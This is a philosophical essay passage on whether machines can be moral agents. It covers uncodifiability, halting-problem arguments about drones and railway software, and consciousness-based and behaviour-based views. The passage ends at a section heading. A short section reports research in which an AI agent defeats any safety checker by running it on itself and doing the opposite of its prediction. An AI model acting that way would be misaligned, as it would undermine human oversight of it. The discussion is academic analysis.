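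Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already answered a similar objection. It starts from the fact that nobody can write a rule for every situation, such as a faulty traffic light showing red and green together. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how their bodies work. A person might lack a complete set of rules and still be subject to the laws. He added that observers may be unable to find the laws even where they exist. He gave the example of a small program he had written, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier ones.

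The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that a principle can be a useful guide even if people need judgement and sensitivity to apply it. Somebody could therefore believe in moral principles and still doubt that a machine could apply them.

In *Moral psychology as ethical practice*, Popoveniuc (2024) observes that a moral intuition may combine quick assessments of a person's character, of the act and of its consequences, and infers that no rule-based or algorithmic system can settle everyday moral questions. The observation is a good reason to doubt that people apply a single ethical theory, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about algorithms, because a program can also combine three quick assessments. Popoveniuc also claims that sound judgement requires reflection on one's own principles. That would rule out algorithms only if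 such reflection isn't computable, which needs a separate argument.

A view that the philosopher Richard Holton calls principled particularism seems to offer better support. It holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. This does not mean that a program, being a finite text, could not contain morality. A finite program can generate an endless supply of principles, just as a short program can print even numbers for ever.

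Computationalists haven't proved their case either. Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A complete description of a situation would then fix the correct verdict, so there would be a function from descriptions to verdicts. Particularists can accept this, because a gigantic list of situations and verdicts wouldn't explain anything and so wouldn't be a set of principles. An algorithm doesn't have to explain anything, but most functions of this kind have no algorithm. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all the programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The mathematician Georg Cantor's methods show that there are more ways of sorting all possible descriptions into "right" and "wrong" than there are whole numbers, and therefore more than there are programs. McDowell and Dancy don't establish whether the correct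 way of sorting them is computable.

The argument from uncodifiability is stronger as a warning about relevance. The formula for the patient's refusal is easy to compute because somebody has already picked out *r* and *s* from everything that is true on the ward. Learning systems can now pick out features of a text or an image without a list from their designers, so humans aren't the only ones who can find relevant features. But a machine's training cases, like the pupil's numbers up to 1000, are finite and fit many ways of going on to new cases.

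McDowell notes that children learn to judge new cases from a few examples and some talk about why they matter. He thinks they can do this because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. A machine doesn't share this background to the same extent, so it might agree with people on every familiar case and diverge from them on an unfamiliar one. Its designers can make this less likely with more varied training and testing, but they can't cover every case. McDowell could insist that only a being who lives a human life can have the right sensitivity. The argument would then rest mainly on a claim about human life and experience rather than on the absence of rules.

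Giving up a code of principles also has a practical disadvantage. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* (2004) points out that it is easier to predict what follows from a set of principles than from a set of reasons that can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Someone who wants to know what a machine will do before trusting it can learn more if the machine has principles she can read. Without them, she might want another program to check the machine, and the argument from undecidability begins with the limits of such checkers.

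### The halting problem

Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever on that input.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written such an algorithm, called H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
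2. D uses H to find out whether P would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If H answers "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "no", D stops.

Now suppose the programmer runs D on its own text. If D halts, H must return "yes", but then D loops for ever. If D never halts, H must return "no", but then D halts. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so H can't exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it halts. Anyone can still discover that a program halts by running it until it stops, although a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. Programmers can also prove that many particular programs halt, including all those that contain no loops or other repetition.

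### A drone that may never reach a decision

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting theorem to argue that certain machines can't be moral agents. His target is any explicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, that has learned its principles from examples. The argument has five steps:

1. Many moral questions ask whether an action *x* has a moral property P, such as being permissible.
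2. Moral reasoning also requires *x* to be consistent with the agent's existing moral commitments. Passamonti adopts this requirement from the psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene, and calls the result a "constrained algorithmic moral question".
3. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances, and in time to act on it.
4. Because of the halting theorem, nobody can be certain in advance that the machine will always reach a decision.
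5. The machine is therefore not a moral agent.

He illustrates the argument with a military drone that has three commitments: to destroy military targets, especially aircraft; to minimise collateral damage; and to respect international law. The drone finds enemy aircraft at a base, calculates that a strike is consistent with all three commitments and locks its course. Civilians then gather near the target, apparently as human shields, and the drone must work out whether to strike or abort. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out the original strike without having decided to do so in the new circumstances.

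To rule out the possibility that the drone never reaches a decision, Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine", a separate device whose only task is to determine whether the drone will reach one. He argues that, by the halting theorem, such a device can't be guaranteed to give the right answer, so the drone may kill the civilians because its moral computation never finishes.

The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong. It rules out a single algorithm that can tell whether any given program will halt, but the drone's operators need to check only one program. For some individual programs, no algorithm can determine for every input whether they will halt, but many others are easy to prove certain to halt. A standard neural network that classifies an image performs a fixed number of calculations, which depends on its size, and then stops. Passamonti claims that his conclusion holds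 for every kind of machine learning, partly because people can't interpret what such systems learn. He is mistaken, because engineers can know that an image classifier of this kind will halt without understanding anything it has learned.

Engineers could also give the drone a timer, so that it aborts if it hasn't reached a verdict within two seconds. Every run would then end, but the choice of default would need its own moral defence. Aborting seems right when civilians are near the target, but it could lead to many deaths if the drone were about to intercept a missile heading for a village. Passamonti might object that running out of time isn't deciding. However, a soldier who holds fire under a standing order about doubtful cases is also carrying out a decision that somebody made earlier, and few people would say that he is no longer a moral agent.

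Even a guarantee of halting wouldn't be enough, because a moral agent must decide in time. A drone that took a century to reach the right answer would halt, but the civilians would have died long before. The halting theorem doesn't address this requirement, since it is about what a program would do with unlimited time.

Passamonti contrasts the drone with a human operator, who he says would always reach a decision, even if only to continue. He gives no evidence for this, and people sometimes hesitate until it is too late to act. Nobody can be certain in advance that an operator will reach a decision in every situation. If moral agency required such certainty, humans wouldn't be moral agents either. Turing made a similar point about mathematical limits in 1950, when he noted that people had proved that machines have them but had only asserted that the human intellect doesn't.

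Passamonti also explicitly assumes, without proof, that moral reasoning can take the form of an algorithm, so he can't use this argument to show that moral judgement isn't computable. He accepts that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions. His conclusion is about what people can know for certain about the drone before it acts, and their uncertainty about an agent isn't a defect in the agent's judgement.

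### Suspicious software at a railway switch

In a stronger example, the machine itself must answer an undecidable question in order to act rightly. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, construct it by changing the trolley problem until the only obstacle left is computational. In an early version, a villainess is trying to turn a trolley towards some workers, and a bystander could stop her by shooting her. The bystander doesn't know that the switch has rusted and the villainess can't move it. Neither a human nor a robot could be sure of doing the right thing, because both lack that fact.

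In the final version, the villainess, who claims to have reformed, has written software to control a new railway switch. A robot detains her while it examines the code. If the software could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, the robot must keep her in custody. Otherwise, it must release her and let her install the software. The code determines which action is right, and the robot can read all of it, but Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find the answer.

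Their proof works even if she truthfully promises that her software will always finish quickly. For any program B with a fixed input, she could write software that runs B for *n* steps when it receives a signal *n* symbols long. If B halts by then, the software directs the trolley towards the workers, and otherwise it leaves the switch alone. Each run is short, but some signal causes a disaster if and only if B eventually halts. A robot that could always detect dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem. A timer on the software doesn't help, because the robot would have to account for infinitely many possible signals.

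The robot, however, knows what it should do if the software is dangerous and what it should do if the software is safe, but can't find out which is true. A doctor who can't find out whether a new drug will harm her patient doesn't lack moral judgement for that reason, and may show good judgement by choosing an older drug. The robot could similarly release the engineer and leave her software uninstalled. Englert and colleagues exclude this compromise by defining moral behaviour as the correct treatment of the engineer in every case. They don't say whether a human guard could meet this standard.

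They recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a precise specification and a proof that the software meets it. A computer can check such a proof, even though no algorithm can determine for every program whether it is safe. A robot that accepted only software with a valid proof would always reach an answer and, if the specification was right, would never install dangerous code. But it would reject some harmless programs that nobody had managed to prove safe. Its designers would have to decide that rejecting harmless programs was better than accepting dangerous ones, which is itself a moral judgement.

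Undecidability also arises when machines try to follow ethical theories perfectly. Stenseke attributes a mixture of undecidability and intractability to several sources, including logic, the meaning of moral terms, and surroundings that an agent can only partly observe. Suppose, for example, a machine's duties are written in first-order logic, a standard formal language for claims about "all" and "some", and the machine has to work out whether they forbid a certain act. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no algorithm can determine, for all premises and conclusions in this language, whether the conclusion follows. A designer can avoid the problem by using a simpler logic, but some rules can't be expressed in it.

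Stenseke concludes from the undecidability and intractability results that perfect moral machines are impossible. But nobody has shown that humans can solve the undecidable problems either, and people don't usually think a person must be morally perfect to be a moral agent.

### What no checker can guarantee

The most general of these results is Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describe the halting problem as contaminating many other problems in this way.

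No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a harmful order. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P halts. We would write a new program that runs P without letting P send anything, and then sends a harmful order. The new program sends the order if and only if P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves the general theorem by the same construction, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends it to agents that interact with their surroundings.

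*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this reasoning to current AI agents, which combine a language model with a computer that runs the programs the model writes. The model does a limited amount of work to produce each piece of text, but the programs it writes may run forever. For any algorithm meant to predict whether agents are dangerous, Franco and Gershenson construct an agent that the algorithm misjudges. The agent runs the algorithm on its own description and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

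These proofs don't depend on how danger is defined. Franco and Gershenson leave that to ethics and assume only that at least one program is dangerous. A hospital couldn't avoid the result by finding a better moral theory, because Rice's theorem also applies to the property "always treats patients rightly", as long as some programs have it and others don't.

The results depend on unlimited time and memory. If an agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, an algorithm can in principle determine whether it is safe, although the calculation may take far too long to be useful. The results also concern arbitrary programs, and engineers can build machines that are easier to check. They could test the Andersons' robot on all eighteen possible cases, or require a proof of safety as Englert and colleagues recommend. They can't honestly offer a checker that works for every program. *Ethics Integration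 in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that computer science students learn to recognise product claims that would require such a checker.

Even with a perfect checker of this kind, a hospital would learn only how a machine will behave, not whether it acts for moral reasons.

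## The case that a machine without experience only imitates morality, and the reply

Many philosophers think that a machine that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons, whatever it computes. To conclude that computers can't be moral agents, they need the premises that moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness and that computers lack it. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, considers an "Organic view" that relies on both. On this view, computer-controlled robots lack key properties of living things, so they are unlikely to be sentient and can't be full moral agents. Someone who accepts the first premise but thinks computers could become conscious might still expect some machines to be moral agents one day. Most of the debate is about whether moral agency requires consciousness.

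### Deliberation, blame and acting for the right reasons

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma starts from the ordinary idea that a moral agent is accountable for what it does. Accountability requires two capacities, and the first is choosing one's acts freely. A man isn't accountable for an outburst if somebody injected him with a drug that made him uncontrollably angry. The second is knowing right from wrong. For Himma, this means understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Someone with these abilities can see that pointing a loaded gun at somebody's head and pulling the trigger raises a moral question.

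Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but he argues that they all presuppose it. His case depends on the premise that only a conscious being can really deliberate or understand anything. He also argues that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. He concludes that whether machines can be moral agents depends on whether they can be conscious.

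Himma's premise about deliberation comes close to assuming what he has to prove. A program that compares options and revises its plans does something that at least resembles deliberation, and a functionalist will ask what feeling would add. His point about shame is easier to accept, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Scolding a machine that can't feel ashamed may be pointless, but the machine may still have done something wrong. Scolding may also be useful if it changes what the machine does next. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would need to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond to them appropriately.

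In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is an argument from uncodifiability like McDowell's, and it has the same weakness. The other would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

Purves and colleagues imagine a racist soldier who joins the army to kill people he hates, but who obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills the same people but doesn't care about moral reasons. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, although neither breaks a rule. Purves and colleagues think this is because it matters morally why somebody kills. They compare an autonomous weapon to the sociopath, since it might hit the right targets but couldn't do so for the right reasons.

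This comparison depends on the premise that acting for a reason takes an attitude no computer can have. On one theory, the agent must have something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act, and on another, the fact must strike the agent as salient when it thinks about the act. Functionalists will reply that a machine has a belief if one of its states plays the role of a belief. The weapons that Purves and colleagues have in mind are very limited, and can't play chess or hold a conversation. It is more plausible that such weapons have no beliefs than that no machine could have any.

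They accept that the objection also has an odd consequence. It applies to a landmine that could distinguish soldiers from children, because that mine would choose its victims without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary landmine, which doesn't choose anyone. They add that the discriminating mine could still be a moral improvement, because other considerations can outweigh its lack of right reasons.

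### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could donate to charity or betray a friend, but would never feel compassion or guilt. It could also do harm, but that isn't enough to make it a moral agent, since a hurricane can do harm too. Véliz concludes that the idea of a zombie moral agent is incoherent, and that the algorithms that now help decide who gets a job or goes to jail aren't moral agents for the same reason.

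Véliz reaches this conclusion by asking what kind of autonomy moral agency requires. She thinks a moral agent must be able to govern itself and respond to reasons, and that both abilities require feeling. Being able to act without help isn't enough, because a tornado can do that. Authenticity isn't necessary, because a person who distrusts her own convictions and copies others is still a moral agent. Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy groceries. According to Véliz, the woman's aching arms aren't a reason for the robot, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like, so it is only following an instruction.

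In another of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves its foot, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain.

Véliz's argument depends on her claim that "entities that do not feel cannot value". She follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally and that people also need passions. When people consider hurting someone, they remember what pain is like and flinch. An AI that feels nothing could have a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each, but nothing on the list would matter to it. In her view, an agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though it need not have felt every kind of pain, since somebody who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. If Véliz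 is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents are the same, because no machine could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without being conscious.

Véliz considers the reply that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. She answers that algorithms pursue proxies in place of moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but other cases would follow. This is a reasonable worry about machines that people build, but it doesn't apply to zombies, which by definition never make mistakes that a person wouldn't make. Véliz's only argument that zombies aren't moral agents is her claim about feeling.

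Some of Véliz's evidence is also out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. Language models now often change their answers when a user gives them a reason, and they decline some tasks. Véliz could still say that they don't feel moved by the reason, and her argument depends on that claim.

Véliz also discusses psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but who show no genuine remorse. She agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they aren't full moral agents, and takes this as evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, even if some tolerate pain unusually well. We may learn something from their failings about the importance of guilt and compassion, but we can't learn what would happen to a mind that had never felt anything.

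### Moral emotions and moral imitation

In *Robots and the limits of morality* (2016), the philosopher Rodogno argues that people can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if they "master the normative attribution of certain emotions". Roughly, understanding that an act is wrong requires understanding when it is right to feel emotions such as guilt or anger about it. Semler (2025) sets out this argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* and then rejects it.

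Rodogno compares "wrong" to "red". A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches could sort red objects from blue ones and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw. But she couldn't grasp why a certain colour makes people feel calm or tired, because the connection depends on how the colour looks. A machine without moral emotions would have a similarly limited grasp of wrongness. The argument depends on the premise that only those who have felt moral emotions can make some of the inferences that make up the concept.

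Sanwoolu (2025) makes a more general point about imitation in *Kantian deontology for AI*. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she argues that AI systems' ability to act like moral agents doesn't show that they are moral agents, because human moral agents have certain things that AI systems lack, and copying what people do doesn't supply them.

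Sanwoolu nevertheless thinks imitation could be very useful. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims, or personal principles of action, that they could will everyone to follow. Critics object that Kant ignored context, for example by forbidding people to break even promises made under duress. Some defenders reply that practical judgement takes account of context. Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, do a similar job because they are sensitive to context. An AI system could therefore form maxims that reflect the morally important facts, and behave as a good Kantian would, without being a moral agent.

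She compares such a system to a child who learns honesty by copying adults. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't show that an imitator can never become a moral agent, because children who copy honest adults often grow into honest adults. Something in the child has to change for this to happen, and Himma, Véliz and Rodogno give reasons to think that feeling is part of that change. A person can reject the inference Sanwoolu criticises without accepting these reasons.

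### A moral agent that feels nothing

Semler wrote her doctoral thesis at Oxford under Véliz, among others, but reached the opposite conclusion about consciousness, that a moral agent doesn't need it. She imagines computer scientists and philosophers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness, and she argues that they could succeed. By a moral agent, she means a genuine source of moral action, which can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Her argument keeps to this standard, which she thinks Floridi and Sanders lower.

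Semler separates phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A mental state is access conscious if other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning, can use its contents. A zombie that touches a hot stove may scream and pull its hand away, because the information about the stove is available to it, but it feels no pain. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness but denies that it needs phenomenal consciousness.

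Semler also distinguishes having the capacity for moral agency from exercising it. Other philosophers had argued that a person can act well on a particular occasion without being aware of her reasons. A nurse, for example, may catch a falling patient before she has thought about it. Their claim is about exercising moral agency, so it is compatible with the view that only conscious beings have the capacity. Semler makes the more controversial claim that a being could have the capacity without ever having felt anything.

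A moral agent must first be able to act intentionally, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. In one of Semler's examples, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and this desire need not come with any feeling either. Some theories define desire by pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

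However, Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people. An opponent could say that Kaitlyn's belief counts as a belief only because she could consciously think about Switzerland if asked. The examples show that people can exercise agency without feeling, but Semler needs to show that a being without experience can have the capacity for agency. The leading theories of belief support her better, because none of them requires the believer to feel anything, whether they define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role.

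A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which is why toddlers can act but aren't moral agents. Semler sets a fairly high standard for having a concept. Someone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" should also be able to think "cats are cute" and "dogs are scary". An agent with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention and apply its concepts in sophisticated ways. Semler sees no reason why this should require feeling. People can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, if they know it is rough.

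Pain is a harder case because how it feels seems central to what it is. Semler answers that people also have a third-personal concept of pain, which they use when they think about someone else's. A being could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act, and Semler thinks this would be enough for it to know its obligations. She grants that it wouldn't have the whole concept of pain, but she thinks nobody has the whole of any concept.

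Semler uses a similar point against Rodogno. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers dispute whether she learns something new when she first sees red, but Semler says they take it as given that she already had the concept. Rodogno's blind woman can likewise learn that blue calms people and study the brain mechanisms that explain it. Rodogno might reply that she has learned about the connection without grasping it. But that would be a gap in her understanding, and it is harder to maintain that she lacks the concept entirely.

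### Reasons and understanding without feeling

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose that Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He has to be able to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the short way, and control his decision accordingly, so that he would choose differently if the facts were different. Feelings help people do all three. A person who sees a bystander in pain may react at once, while a being without feelings would need other ways to get the same information. Semler argues that it matters whether an agent gets the information, not how.

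Véliz thinks that agents must also feel the pull of their reasons. Semler replies that people sometimes reason their way to a decision when they feel no pull, or when they feel equal pulls in opposite directions. Semler doubts that anyone would call a person unresponsive to reasons if it turned out that no feelings had influenced her long series of flexible and considerate decisions. Feelings also mislead people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has claimed that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they aren't susceptible to fear or frustration. Even if he is right, better behavior wouldn't settle whether the machines were acting for moral reasons.

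Moral understanding is the hardest of Semler's four capacities, since someone might respond to reasons by following a rulebook they don't understand. She borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. An agent that understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in its own words, and move from reasons to conclusions and back, including in new but similar cases. These abilities all involve reasoning, and none obviously involves feeling.

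Many people think moral agency also requires empathy. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy that human moral decisions depend on. Semler relies on a distinction between cognitive empathy, or representing what another person feels, and affective empathy, or feeling it too. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency requires affective empathy. On the evidence she uses, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse. Semler points out that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, and that if they aren't, the cause may be their difficulty in governing themselves rather than their lack of affective empathy.

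She then argues that people understand a great deal they haven't experienced. Mel has been sad, but someone with depression could fairly criticise her for assuming this means she understands depression. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand why it matters morally that someone else is one. People also understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they can't imagine what being one is like. Similarly, the philosopher Lidal Dror thinks that what matters about oppression is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than "what exactly the hurt feels like".

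Semler admits that all these people have felt something. Véliz claimed only that an agent needs some basic acquaintance with pleasure and pain from which to extend its understanding, not that it must share a victim's exact experience. People may understand that octopuses can suffer by extending their own experience in this way. Semler's examples show that this can go badly wrong, but they don't show that anyone could manage with no experience at all. For this reason she calls her claim partly speculative, and she says that her opponents must now explain what the basic acquaintance contributes.

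### Caring and the charge of changing the subject

Even if a machine without feelings understood morality, it might not care about it. People are often kind because it feels good, or avoid cruelty because they would feel guilty. Semler replies that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the theory that people always act for their own benefit. If people sometimes help others because it is right, regardless of how it makes them feel, then moral motivation doesn't require the goal of feeling good. A being without feelings could still want others to do well. It might even have more desires for others' good than for its own, since satisfying its own desires would bring it no pleasure.

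This reply is effective against the idea that people do good for the sake of a warm glow, but less so against Véliz, who can agree that a kind person's goal is the other person's welfare. She claims that only beings with feelings can care about such a goal. Véliz takes from Hume the idea that sentiments move people to act, while Semler cites a contemporary Humean theory that defines a desire by its role in producing action and not by any feeling. Semler's robot can have moral desires if that theory is right, but it may not if caring takes more than a state with the right role.

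Semler also considers the objection that what she describes is not genuine moral agency. Her opponents could insist that only conscious intentional actions make a being a genuine source of moral action. She answers that they would have to explain what is special about these actions, and that they might have to say people do not exercise moral agency when they act without awareness. The opponents could avoid this result by requiring only that the agent be conscious in general, but they would still have to explain how consciousness helps with an act in which it plays no part.

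Semler accepts that some philosophers will disagree with her, because their theories of moral responsibility give emotions a central place. She says they could even treat her argument as a reason to prefer those theories.

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that a future machine without consciousness could in principle be a fully responsible moral agent and still be unsuitable for some roles in the moral community. She thinks existing AI systems aren't moral agents because they lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only a minimal level of the moral competence an agent would need. She objects to delegating moral decisions to them even when their answers are reliable, because this replaces a moral action with mere behaviour.

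The thesis separates agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. This distinction helps answer Himma's argument. If blame makes sense only for beings that can feel shame, a machine without feelings might be able to do wrong but not be responsible for it in his sense.

### A nurse that knows pain only by description

Imagine a robot nurse that has no feelings but reliably prevents pain. It has learned about pain from textbooks and from what thousands of patients have told it. Before it changes the dressing on a burn, it gives the patient a painkiller and waits for the drug to work. It notices when a proud patient is pretending to be comfortable. It knows that a numb leg can be injured without hurting, and that an amputee can feel pain in a foot he no longer has.

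By Semler's standard, the robot has the concept of pain because it can tell pain from injury and from complaining, and can apply the concept to new cases. It can also estimate how bad a pain is by comparing what patients say, what they will give up to avoid it, and how they later feel about their choices. A human nurse also has memories of her own pain, which may help her or may mislead her about a patient who is very different from her.

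The robot has more trouble explaining why pain is bad. It can say that people in pain want it to stop, but people also want dull speeches to stop. If it says that pain is worse than a dull speech, its evidence is again what people say and do. A human nurse may not be able to explain why pain is bad any better than the robot can, but she knows from her own experience that a bad burn is awful, while the robot knows it only second-hand.

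This is probably the best reason to think the robot lacks something morally important. It may not disqualify the robot as a moral agent, because people also act on second-hand reasons. Someone who reads about a flood and sends money to the victims acts for a moral reason, even if she has never lost anything to a flood herself. Véliz would reply that the donor knows what some losses are like, whereas the robot doesn't know what anything is like.

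People born unable to feel physical pain come closer to the robot's position. They too know pain mainly by description, and few people would say that for that reason they can't understand why they shouldn't burn anyone. Véliz can reply that they have felt fear and grief, and so have the basic acquaintance she requires. That reply means that the required acquaintance needn't be with physical pain, and that someone can learn from grief what is wrong with burning people. But Semler's example of Mel and depression suggests that even extending sadness to depression is risky.

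Whether the robot has a moral motive depends on what it wants, which its everyday behaviour doesn't reveal. One robot might want patients to be free of pain, while another wants low numbers on the ward's pain charts. Suppose a patient who is obviously suffering writes "0" because he hopes to go home early. The robot that wants low numbers leaves him alone, and the other gives him a painkiller. *Moral Agency* (Nailer, 2022) characterises the most basic kind of moral agent by its ability to have desires about others' mental states. On this account, the robot that wants only low numbers lacks the relevant kind of desire. The other robot has it, unless something must be felt to count as a desire.

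Philosophers also disagree about how good a moral agent's motives have to be. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weakest view requires only that an agent can conform to some moral rules, even if its motive is fear of punishment. Both robots might qualify on this view. The Kantian view requires the ability to rise above one's feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. A robot without feelings has none to rise above, but it may still be able to act for the law's sake. On an intermediate view, altruistic impulses are enough. This view is the most favourable to Véliz, because an impulse is easily understood as a feeling. A functionalist, however, would count the second robot's desire to relieve patients as an altruistic impulse.

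The robot that wants patients to be free of pain therefore seems to have the concept, and it has a motive on any theory that defines desires by what they do. But it lacks first-hand knowledge of why its goal is worth pursuing. A patient might also want a nurse who can feel sorry for him, which could be a good reason to prefer a human even if the robot is also a moral agent.

### What would settle the dispute

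No test of behaviour could settle whether a zombie can be a moral agent, because zombies behave as people do. But experiments could help show whether machines need feelings to act well. If, in unfamiliar cases, machines without feelings kept making mistakes that people with feelings avoid, Véliz's worry about proxies would become more serious. Researchers would have to know which machines have feelings, however, and rule out other explanations, such as poor training.

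Semler says that a successful defence of the consciousness requirement must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough to understand what is wrong with causing it, and how some acquaintance with pain helps an agent to understand the rest of morality. Defenders could begin to meet the first demand by pointing out that the robot nurse's knowledge is second-hand. The second looks harder to meet, because it isn't obvious what anyone learns from a burn about unfair elections or broken promises that hurt nobody. Véliz might say that an agent without any feelings couldn't care about elections or promises either, but this again assumes that caring has to be felt.

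Semler would have to show that a state which only plays the role of a desire can amount to caring about somebody. Most of her examples involve people, who have felt desires as well as unfelt ones. A good theory of caring would do more to settle the question than more examples would.

A theory of consciousness might also settle part of the dispute between Semler and Véliz. If every system that works the way a human mind does must be conscious, zombies are impossible, and a machine with a complete copy of human moral psychology would have feelings. Both could then agree that this machine met the requirements for moral agency. They would still disagree about a machine that responded to moral reasons in some other way and felt nothing.

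## The case that conduct and social practice decide who is a moral agent

Semler and Véliz disagree about what must go on inside a moral agent. Other philosophers think moral agency doesn't depend on anything hidden. Some judge it by conduct, and others by an entity's part in practices such as giving reasons, apologising and blaming. On either of these views, a care robot could be a moral agent even if nobody ever found out whether it feels anything.

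### Levels of abstraction

The best-known view based on conduct comes from Floridi and Sanders. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that people can't say whether something is an agent without specifying which of its features they are observing. They call such a set of features a level of abstraction. A buyer may look at a car's security and previous owners, a mechanic at its engine and bodywork, and an insurer at its running costs and market value. Each can describe the car correctly while ignoring the features the others observe.

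At a given level, an agent must meet three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the agent can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Most philosophers mean much more than this by "autonomy", so Behdadi and Munthe (2020) call the same criterion "independence" in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*.

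Floridi and Sanders illustrate the levels with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After each game, the operator removes the beads that led to a loss, or adds more beads of the colours that led to a draw or a win. After enough games, Menace never loses.

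Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves that the board doesn't determine. At this level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, because one game is too short to show learning. Someone who watches a long tournament sees its play improve, so at that level Menace meets all three criteria. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. At this level the beads are part of Menace's state and its rules never change, so it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

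A company could apparently turn its program from an agent into a non-agent by publishing the code, which seems odd. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others. Humans are the standard example of moral agents, so a suitable level for discussing moral agency must be one at which humans qualify. If scientists could describe a brain as completely as Menace's boxes, humans might also fail the test of adaptability at that level of detail. This reply gives a fair reason to ignore the code when asking about moral agency, but it also means the criteria can't tell us what is special about humans.

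### The medicine robot and the spam filter

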